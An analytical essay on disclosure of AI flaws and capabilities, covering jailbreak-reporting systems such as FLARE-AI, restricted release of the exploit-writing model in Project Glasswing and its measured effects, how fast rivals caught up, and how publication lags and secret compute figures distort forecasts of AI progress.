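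A researcher who finds a jailbreak that works on several models may have to report it to each company separately. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. One form had 53 fields and another had seven. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. The survey found little evidence that AI developers passed reports on to competitors, even when their models might share the same weakness. It concludes that the existing systems are hard to use and don't fit together, citing 2025 work in which Longpre and several co-authors called for better reporting of AI flaws.

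Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. Researchers first report whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to submit as evidence. Only six fields are compulsory. Researchers can keep the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, government agencies, flaw databases and coordinators, including CERT/CC.

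Researchers disagree about how far software security methods can solve these problems. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body, like CERT/CC for software, that would grade jailbreak reports by a common standard, tell all affected companies at once and set a limited embargo. *Position* (2024) argues that adapting existing processes to AI is bound to fail, partly because nobody has settled who owns a vulnerability in an AI system. A jailbreak in a customer-service chatbot, for instance, may come from the company that built the chatbot or from the developer of the underlying model.

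Longpre and colleagues have not yet shown that FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending a report to more recipients also makes a leak more likely. If each recipient had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 5% with five recipients and 26% with thirty. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by letting researchers choose the recipients and not storing reports centrally, but a researcher who wants to warn every affected company still has to trust all of them to keep the report secret.

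## Announcing or withholding a dangerous AI capability

A jailbreak unlocks something a model can already do. Earlier, when internal tests show that a new model can do something dangerous, its developer must decide whether to tell the public and whom to let use the model. An announcement can show that the capability is possible, explain how the developer achieved it, or come with the model itself. Each of these options puts the capability within reach of more people than the one before, from those who could build it themselves to anyone who can run the model.

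Even announcing only that a capability exists can affect a rival's decision to pursue it. Suppose that giving a model some new ability would cost $100 million and be worth $300 million if it worked. The project is worth starting only if the chance of success is above one in three. A company that puts the chance at 20% expects to lose $40 million, so it doesn't start. If another developer then announces success, the company might raise its estimate to 80% and expect to gain $140 million. But a company that already put the chance at 60% would have started anyway, and learns much less from the announcement.

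### GPT-2 and the two students

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a family of language models called GPT-2 but did not immediately release the trained parameters of the larger ones, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake product reviews, comments and news stories. It chose a staged release and called it "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from software security. Two master's students at Brown University then replicated GPT-2 and published their version. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile. One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, contrasted OpenAI's delay of several months with the month or so that finders of software flaws often wait before publishing them.

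The replication proved that two technically trained students could rebuild the model from public information, but not that someone who wanted to post fake reviews could do the same. The students wanted to show that withholding the model would fail, and they helped make it fail by publishing their copy, which gave the model to people who could not have rebuilt it.

A developer can keep a capability from the public only while everyone else who could reproduce it also withholds it. If n groups can rebuild a model, and each independently has a probability q of publishing it within a year, the chance that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q is 10%, that chance is about 35% with ten groups and 0.5% with fifty.

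The comparison with software flaws was also weaker than it seemed, because no patch could stop people from believing convincing text or faked voices on the telephone. Delaying release helped only if someone used the time to prepare, for example by building tools to detect machine-written text. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that generates disinformation, to help develop such tools. The team published the code, offered the larger trained model to researchers who asked by email, and released that model to everyone several months later.

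Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, argued for prompt release from opposite premises. He first criticised OpenAI's delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. He later defended the immediate release of a Salesforce model by arguing that the models were dangerous, so researchers needed access to guard against misuse.

### Project Glasswing

Delaying the release of an AI model that finds software flaws has a more concrete use, because defenders can find and patch the flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic tried this with Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April and said that Anthropic did not plan to make it generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, would use it to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Anthropic also gave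 access to more than 40 other organisations, which it did not name.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an exploit and then combine them into a complete attack. It worried less about the model's ability to find complex flaws.

Anthropic revealed that the capability existed, published test scores, and described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic withheld the model and the details of unpatched flaws. But it also attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so a rival could infer that ordinary work on better coding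 models might produce the same ability.

The partners had started using the model several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source organisations. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most of these new partners could affect more than 100 million people.

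### What the project found and fixed

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to an Anthropic update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). The update gave examples but no breakdown by partner. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

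More figures are available for the open-source software that Anthropic itself scanned. The table combines the May update, a mailing-list post that recorded Anthropic's dashboard the next day, Garrity's September analysis, and the dashboard on 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
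| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,560 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 16% | 12% |

The share of reports with a patch fell in the autumn, even though the number of patches rose by half, because Anthropic roughly doubled the number of reports. Maintainers had also had little time to deal with the newest reports.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help get flaws fixed. Maintainers had fixed only 5% of the flaws that Anthropic reported directly, but Lbath and colleagues found that they had fixed 25% of those that outside security firms had reviewed first. The firms gave priority to the most serious flaws, so the review itself may explain only part of the difference.

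In May, Anthropic gave several reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, and it might have missed fixes that maintainers released without an advisory. Maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The security specialist Bruce Schneier was not satisfied. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he wrote that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details.

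Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He may be right that much of the bug-finding did not need Mythos, since Anthropic said that public models could already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. But Anthropic's main reason for restricting Mythos was its ability to exploit flaws, and independent tests showed its clearest advantage in exploitation. In one test run by CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, Mythos scored 57.2, against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

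Garrity's criticisms are more specific. In September, the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, while the ledger listed 202. Anthropic had withdrawn another 245 entries. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells vulnerability data, but the totals are public and anyone could compare them. The ledger's infrequent updates may explain the difference in totals, but they don't explain the difference in severity ratings.

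The hashes in the ledger cannot settle these questions, because a matching hash shows only that a document is unchanged, not that it describes a real flaw. Anthropic also notes that it takes the date beside an entry from its own records, and that this date may be earlier than the day it computed the hash.

The dashboard's headline accuracy of 94.2% covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed, about a sixth of all candidates. It also counts real bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers do not intend to fix. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of the project's effect.

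### Companies with and without access

The counts alone cannot show how many flaws the partners would have found without Mythos. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, estimated this by comparing 13 Glasswing firms with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic bars from all its models. The 13 were the twelve launch partners, counting Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The comparison ran from October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch, and used this regression:

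log(1 + N_it) = α_i + δ_t + βA_it + e_it

N_it is the number of vulnerabilities in firm i's products that became public in month t. α_i captures the firm's usual level, and δ_t captures anything that changed disclosures by the same proportion at every firm that month. A_it is 1 once a Glasswing firm has access and 0 otherwise, and e_it is what the other terms leave unexplained. The coefficient β measures the extra growth in disclosures at the Glasswing firms compared with the Chinese ones.

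Mosk estimated β at 0.784, which means that disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to the Chinese firms (e^0.784 ≈ 2.19). For a firm that had averaged 29 disclosures a month, that is 36 more. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose even more, to about two and a half times their earlier level. Mosk found no effect when repeating the analysis with a launch date one year earlier than the real one.

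Compared with 26 large firms outside China, the estimated increase was only about 40%, and less certain. This comparison covers only the first two months of the project, ending in May, because some of those firms may have received access in June.

It is also unclear how much of the growth came from Mythos. The firms' own security teams found about four of the published flaws per firm each month before they had access, and 32 afterwards. This increase is the best evidence that the model helped, but it accounts for only about a third of the total growth. Reports from outside the affected firm roughly tripled as well, mostly from people with no credited finds in 2024. Some of these people may have worked for other Glasswing partners, but independent researchers had no access to Mythos and may have used public AI tools, which were also improving. The comparison with Chinese firms removes the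 effect of those tools only if Chinese firms' disclosures benefited equally from them.

Researchers who already specialised in Glasswing firms' code behaved differently from the newcomers. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers with at least one credited find in 2024. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on Glasswing firms' products reported 57% fewer flaws in them than one who had never worked on them. That specialist also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the products of other firms outside China, and was no more likely to stop reporting altogether. Companies pay outside researchers for valid reports, so the specialists had reason to avoid code that its owner was searching with a better tool.

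This shift spreads some of the benefit to firms without access, but the shift was small. Credited finds are so rare that the 57% drop amounts to about one fewer flaw per specialist every two years. Part of the drop may also come from a decline that began in 2025.

The firms did not take noticeably longer to fix the flaws in Mosk's sample, but the sample includes only flaws that had been fixed, so it would miss a growing backlog. Together, the 13 firms disclosed about 470 more flaws a month than expected. At that rate, disclosing 10,000 flaws would take almost two years. The comparison is inexact, because the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and some flaws in a company's private systems may never need a public record. But the gap between the two figures suggests that many flaws were still waiting for a fix.

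### Real protection or a larger denominator

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.42% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, this share fell by 0.92 percentage points, or about two-thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. The share could have fallen without any drop in attacks if the firms had published many more flaws and attackers had ignored the additional ones, so the project did not necessarily prevent two-thirds of the attacks.

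The rise in published flaws could by itself account for most of the estimated fall in the share that attackers exploited. At 29 flaws each, the 13 firms published about 377 a month, and attackers exploited 1.42% of them, or 5.4. If the firms published 2.19 times as many, or 826, and attackers still exploited 5.4, the share would be 0.65%, which is 0.77 points lower. The remaining 0.15 points of the estimated fall are much less than the standard error of 0.44.

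Mosk reached the same conclusion by counting exploited vulnerabilities. The Glasswing firms published about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. That number also did not change significantly relative to the 26 large firms. Mosk attributes the lower share exploited to the larger number of vulnerabilities published, and calls the fall in the share only suggestive.

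The share of disclosed flaws already under attack can also fall because of how people find them. Companies disclose many zero-day vulnerabilities because they have caught attackers using them, while a model that scans code mostly finds flaws that nobody is using. Suppose a firm discloses 100 flaws, ten of which it learned about from attacks. If scanning adds another 100, the share already under attack falls from 10% to 5%, even though attackers are using just as many flaws as before.

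If Glasswing were stopping attacks, the number of zero-day vulnerabilities should fall. It has not fallen so far, but it may be too early to tell. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the exploits they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also had only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect.

The unchanged count is more useful as evidence about the danger of disclosure. The added flaws looked as likely to attract attacks as earlier ones, based on a standard score that predicts exploitation. Relative to the large firms, public exploit code also grew about as fast as disclosures. Yet Mosk found no sign that attackers used the added flaws, which fits the wider pattern in 2026 of disclosures growing much faster than attacks. The counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but not a moderate rise or fall.

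The choice of Chinese firms as the main comparison group adds to the uncertainty. They avoid one problem, since none of them could join the project later, but they differ from the Glasswing firms in several ways:

- Even the 27 best-known Chinese firms disclosed only about five flaws a month each, compared with 29 for a Glasswing firm.
- Chinese law makes firms report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what researchers can publish or share abroad.
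- Public evidence of attacks on Chinese products typically appears 175 days after a flaw's publication, but on the day of publication for Glasswing firms.
- Only eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in the sample had known attacks within three months, so one or two more would noticeably change the comparison.

Chinese firms also had AI models from domestic developers, so the study measures the advantage of Mythos over other AI tools, not over having no AI. The study found no sign that China changed its disclosure rules or practice around the launch, a change that would have distorted the results.

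The timing of the drop depends on the comparison group. The exploited share fell significantly within one month of publication but not within three relative to the Chinese firms, and within three months but not one relative to the 26 large firms. If publication really protected firms, the drop would more likely have the same timing in both comparisons.

### How soon others caught up

Restricted access gives defenders a lead only until attackers can use a similar model. Lbath and colleagues measured how long abilities took to spread from the first system that showed them, which might be available only inside a laboratory. They counted an ability as reaching the public when anyone could sign up for a system that had it. The table covers systems that could do a whole task on real software without human help.

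| Task and quality of the results | Months to a public system | Months to an open-weight system |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws, mostly correct | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Confirming flaws, mostly correct | 2.3 | 9.9 |
| Finding flaws, as reliable as an expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Confirming flaws, as reliable as an expert | 8.9 | 13.7 |
| Writing patches, mostly correct | 0.2 | 9.5 (inferred) |
| Checking patches, mostly correct | 6.4 | 11.8 (inferred) |

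These delay estimates depend heavily on a few reports. If Lbath and colleagues set aside the earliest source at either end, their 8.9-month estimate could become anything from 0.2 to 9.7 months. They also regard the delays as upper bounds, because people may use a new ability for some time before anyone documents it.

The table does not show how long it took to match Mythos. The first system to find flaws as reliably as an expert tested Android apps and appeared in August 2025, eight months before Glasswing. Mythos stood out because it did the same in code that experts and automated tools had already searched for years. By early November 2026, Lbath and colleagues had found no public or open-weight system that had demonstrated this ability.

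The lead in writing exploits, however, was much shorter. Z.ai announced its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on 14 August and released the parameters about two weeks later, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits for browser engines in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. That difference could easily be due to chance.

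CAISI (2026) judged that Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, released in June, had about the same hacking ability as a Claude model from February. It scored less than half as high as Mythos on CAISI's exploitation test. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model and attributed all the improvement to further training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai let the model practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments. So a developer with a good base model may need only a few months of extra training to make large gains.

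Broader measures give somewhat longer delays. Across twelve security tests, open-weight models matched the scores of closed models about eight months later. AISI estimates a delay of four to seven months. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, but Z.ai came close on one important ability in less than three months.

It is hard to tell whether the announcement helped rivals catch up. In an academic test, GPT-5.5 wrote working exploits for 120 of 898 real flaws, compared with 157 for Mythos. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 only 16 days after the announcement, so it must have done nearly all the work before it heard about Glasswing. Z.ai had more time to respond, and it trained a model specifically on security tasks, as one would expect of a company that had just learned how much was possible. But it also had ordinary commercial reasons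 to do so, and earlier systems had already shown that AI could find real flaws.

### What the lead time was worth

About 140 days passed between the announcement of Mythos and the release of GLM-5.3's parameters. In the earlier model of patching, the share of exposed Microsoft systems halves every 36 days. If a patch had been ready on the first day, only about 7% would still have been exposed when the open-weight model came out. For network appliances, whose exposed share halves every 369 days, 77% would still have been exposed. If the patch took 90 days to write, the shares rise to 38% and 91%. These 140 days therefore helped companies much more if they could patch quickly and update their customers' machines automatically.

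It was least useful for flaws that nobody had fixed by the end of August. Anthropic's September count included 421 patches, but more than 2,000 reported flaws were still unpatched, and people had not yet checked most of the other candidates. Anyone with a comparable model could look for the same flaws, without the safeguards or monitoring that Anthropic can apply to its own users.

Protection was also unequal. Mosk compares the restriction to an export control, except that a private company set it. Anthropic's partners received a better tool, while Chinese and Russian firms could not get it, and most small companies elsewhere had no access either. A patch to Windows or Linux protects a hospital in Shanghai as well as one in Chicago. But defenders everywhere also depend on some software from companies that Anthropic did not choose, and a hospital gains no protection for its router if the manufacturer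 lacks access.

Anthropic reasonably chose large suppliers first, since one repair in their products can protect millions of people. But it also had commercial interests in the programme. It gained publicity, and partners had to pay to keep using the model once their free credits ran out. The company selected the users, set the conditions and published the main statistics. In its launch announcement, it suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to run such work. Such a body could have checked the totals that Garrity could not reconcile.

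Complete secrecy would have avoided alerting rivals, but it would have been hard to maintain while giving defenders the model. More than 50 organisations had access by the launch, and news of the model had already leaked in March. Without an announcement, attackers and rivals might have learned of the capability from such leaks before most defenders did.

The public announcement also alerted defenders outside the programme. Mosk notes that the head of the US Federal Reserve warned the chief executives of the largest banks about the model. In May, Anthropic said that many organisations without access to Mythos had begun searching their own code with public models, and that customers had used one such model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. These defenders needed to know that the danger was close, but could act on the warning without Mythos. Because the most capable rivals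 were already close to the same capability, the warning was probably more valuable than keeping the model secret.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Anthropic's restrictions and argued that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced tools too. Open release gives them that access, but it gives attackers the same access. Z.ai first let selected security partners use the model for two weeks. Even if every patch had been ready on the first day, about three-quarters of the exposed Microsoft systems would still have been unpatched when the two weeks ended. Anthropic can extend restricted access if repairs take longer than it expected, but Z.ai cannot take back a model that people have downloaded.

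## How delays in publishing AI results distort forecasts

Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the company announced it. Anyone who forecast AI progress from public information in those weeks was relying on evidence from older, weaker models. A publication lag like this makes outsiders underestimate what AI can do now. If the lag is getting longer or shorter, it also misleads them about the speed of progress.

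### A model of the lag

Suppose capability inside the laboratories rises by g points a year on some index. After t years it is

C(t) = C₀ + gt

Outsiders learn of results L years late, so at time t they see the level that the laboratories had reached at t − L:

V(t) = C₀ + g(t − L)

The visible level is too low by gL. If the lag changes over time, differentiating V gives the pace that outsiders see:

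dV/dt = g(1 − dL/dt)

If the lag L is constant, dL/dt is zero and outsiders measure the pace correctly, even though every level they see is out of date. Progress looks too slow when the lag is growing and too fast when it is shrinking. If the laboratories stop publishing, the lag grows by a day every day, dL/dt is 1, and progress seems to have stopped.

For example, suppose g is 14 points a year, close to how fast the best scores have recently risen on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Suppose also that the lag grows steadily from three months to nine over a year, and that the laboratories publish their backlog over the next three months, returning the lag to three months.

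| Time | Level inside | Lag | Level outsiders see | Visible pace since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 3 months | 96.5 | |
| After 12 months | 114 | 9 months | 103.5 | 7 points a year |
| After 15 months | 117.5 | 3 months | 114 | 42 points a year |

The true pace never changed, but outsiders saw it halve and then rise sixfold. A forecaster who extended the first year's trend would expect a visible level of 110.5 at the end of the second year, while one who extended the trend of the last three months would expect 145.5. If the lag stayed at three months, the visible level would be 124.5. If the laboratories had published the whole backlog in one day, outsiders would have seen a jump of 7 points, or half a year's progress.

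A shrinking lag can make progress appear to accelerate only for a limited time, because the lag cannot fall below zero. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the index, found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. If the true rate of progress had not changed, the lag would have had to shrink by almost 11 months a year for two years to produce that result. Outsiders would have had to start nearly two years behind, which is hard to believe.

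The formula also assumes that laboratories progress at a steady pace. If their pace doubled four months ago and the lag is six months, outsiders have seen none of the increase yet.

### Disclosed vulnerabilities

Some lags come from deliberate rules. In its May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic called disclosed vulnerabilities "a lagging indicator" of what AI models can do in cybersecurity. By convention, finders publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after it is patched, whichever comes first. Maintainers took two weeks on average to patch serious flaws that Mythos Preview found. A flaw patched 14 days after discovery would therefore become public around day 59.

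The wait to check and report flaws adds to this delay. By the time of the update, Mythos Preview had found 6,202 flaws in open-source software that it rated high or critical in severity, but Anthropic estimated that it had told maintainers about only 530 such flaws. While such a backlog grows, forecasters who count disclosures will underestimate how fast models are finding flaws. If discovery later slows, they may overestimate it. Suppose a model finds 1,000 flaws a month for a year and then finds no more, while people can check only 400 a month. Disclosures will continue at 400 a month for two and a half years, including 18 months after the model stops finding flaws.

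### How far ahead Anthropic's internal models were

Outsiders can seldom measure the lag directly, because they would need to know what a laboratory has not released. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided some of this information on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he notes that laboratories rarely share such data. The charts include three unreleased models, and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, gives their scores on AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index.

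| Month in 2026 | Newest released model | Unreleased model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 175.8 | 1.2 |
| September | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 181.8 | 4.4 |
| November | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 186.3 | 6.9 |

From August to November, the unreleased models' scores rose by 10.5 points and the released models' scores by 4.8. The public releases therefore showed less than half of the company's internal progress, much as in the first year of the example. At the internal pace of 3.5 points a month, the gap between the released and unreleased models grew from about ten days of progress to two months.

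Three months is too short to establish a trend. Scores rise in steps as new models appear, and the gap is usually widest just before a release. If Anthropic finished the newest internal model only after releasing Fable 5.2, the gap on release day was just 2.4 points. The figures are better evidence that a gap of weeks or months existed than that it was widening.

Kaplan's article also shows that a company can shorten the publication lag without releasing a model. Outsiders learned the August model's score after more than three months. They learned the November model's score within about five weeks, although they still could not use the model.

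### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A month earlier, outsiders had received a partial view of the same company. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff examined internal data and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, but did not try the unreleased models themselves.

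METR dated each unreleased model to the day most Anthropic employees could use it. This largely removes the lag from the estimate, because it counts progress from when the company was using a model rather than from when customers got it. On AECI, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

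METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The conclusion was published a week after the study ended, but much of the evidence is still unpublished.

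Brief public statements can also leave out information that would change a forecast. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was also consistent with a much lower figure, such as 1.3.

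That difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders learned this on 5 November, almost four months later. The review was METR's second critical one of the year, after METR (2026) found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

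The acceleration may have been noticeable without the hidden data. Commenting on METR's findings in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that Anthropic's scores on the public index also began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The same new training method may therefore have caused a single speed-up at each company, with Anthropic's coming later.

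The dispute over the cause matters more for forecasts than the exact size of the speed-up. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it stresses how uncertain this figure is. If METR is right, better models could keep increasing the pace, and Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop this within a year. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace might stay at its new level. Suppose the pace has doubled from 15 points a year to 30. Two more years at that pace would add 60 points, but if the pace doubled again in the second year, they would add 90. Some of the evidence METR used to choose between these explanations is redacted.

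The lag may have been short for much of this period. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found two unreleased models with the same dates as public ones. Each differed from its public counterpart by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent trend of 29 points a year. An outsider who followed every release would have missed little of Anthropic's progress at those times.

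### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed how well each of its models had predicted text before the later stages of training. The models had been public for years, but these results had not been published. The measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40%, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

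The figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) show how well the models predicted code that OpenAI had written for its own use and kept out of the training data. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the record of loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR estimates that the decline became roughly four to ten times as fast, allowing for uncertainty.

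The chart uses the dates on which OpenAI released or evaluated the models, so it would steepen if OpenAI began releasing them sooner after training. But for a shrinking lag alone to raise the visible pace 7.1-fold, dL/dt would have to be −6.1. The lag would have had to shrink by more than four and a half years over the nine months from February to November, or by more than two years even at the low end of METR's range. Most of the acceleration in loss must therefore be real, or come from how OpenAI measured it.

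OpenAI's secrecy hid both bad and good news about pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Loss then began falling with GPT-5.3. Outsiders who suspected that OpenAI's pretraining had stalled were right for nearly three years, but they could not tell that they were wrong for most of 2026. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), the researcher Sebastian Raschka welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

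The new data could change a forecast from years to months. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's best released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a loss of 0.761. Someone who knew that figure and the slow trend up to early 2026 would have expected a loss of 0.70 in about 2.8 years. At the faster pace in the new data, the wait is under five months. It is about two and a half months if the forecast starts from an unreleased November model that had already reached 0.732.

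But that calculation assumes that a pace measured over nine months will continue. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that most of the drop has a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming together. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements at once and then used computing power it already had for larger training runs. The result would look like the backlog in the lag model, but the delay was in using the research, not in telling outsiders about it. Progress would slow again once OpenAI had used up the accumulated improvements.

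The measurement may also exaggerate the break. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out, because OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which could affect comparisons with the oldest models.

Epoch's index did not accelerate nearly as much as the fall in loss. One reason is that loss measures only pretraining and leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for doing tasks well. According to 机器之心, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss of 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on AECI. GPT-4.5 had a better loss, 0.876, but scored 137, lower than o1. A fall in loss therefore does not convert directly into points on the index.

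METR researchers have proposed another explanation, that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. They present this as a hypothesis in a research note of 5 December, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its full reports. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises the note.

### Wrong estimates of computing power

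Forecasters also must estimate figures that companies keep secret, such as the computing power used to train a model. On the same day as Kaplan's article, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate this figure for Claude. He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish accepted the competitive disadvantage of disclosing this because the matter had become too important to keep secret.

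Such an error can lead forecasters to credit progress to the wrong cause. Suppose a company's effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, grows twentyfold in a year. Outsiders who think computing grew fivefold will conclude that the algorithms became four times as efficient. If computing in fact only doubled, the algorithms became ten times as efficient. Suppose a chip shortage then stops computing from growing the next year. The outsiders will expect effective computing power to grow fourfold, but if the algorithms keep improving at the same rate, it will grow tenfold.

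As with the lag, a constant error distorts forecasts less than a changing one. If outsiders' estimates were always three times too high, they would still get the growth rate right, because the error would cancel when they compared one year with the next. Anthropic has not given figures for individual models, so outsiders can't tell whether the error was growing. The statement also covers only "most" models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations.

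Kaplan writes that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations. A company with fewer chips can therefore catch up more easily than forecasts based on computing power suggest, provided it can find or copy the algorithms. The shift toward algorithms also weakens rules that use computing power to identify dangerous models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ operations. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most developers because its training is more efficient.

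### Whether insiders forecast differently

If hidden results matter, people who have seen them should make different forecasts than people who haven't. Suppose a survey found that 90% of an AI company's staff but 40% of the public expected AI to make a major scientific discovery within four years, even though the two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

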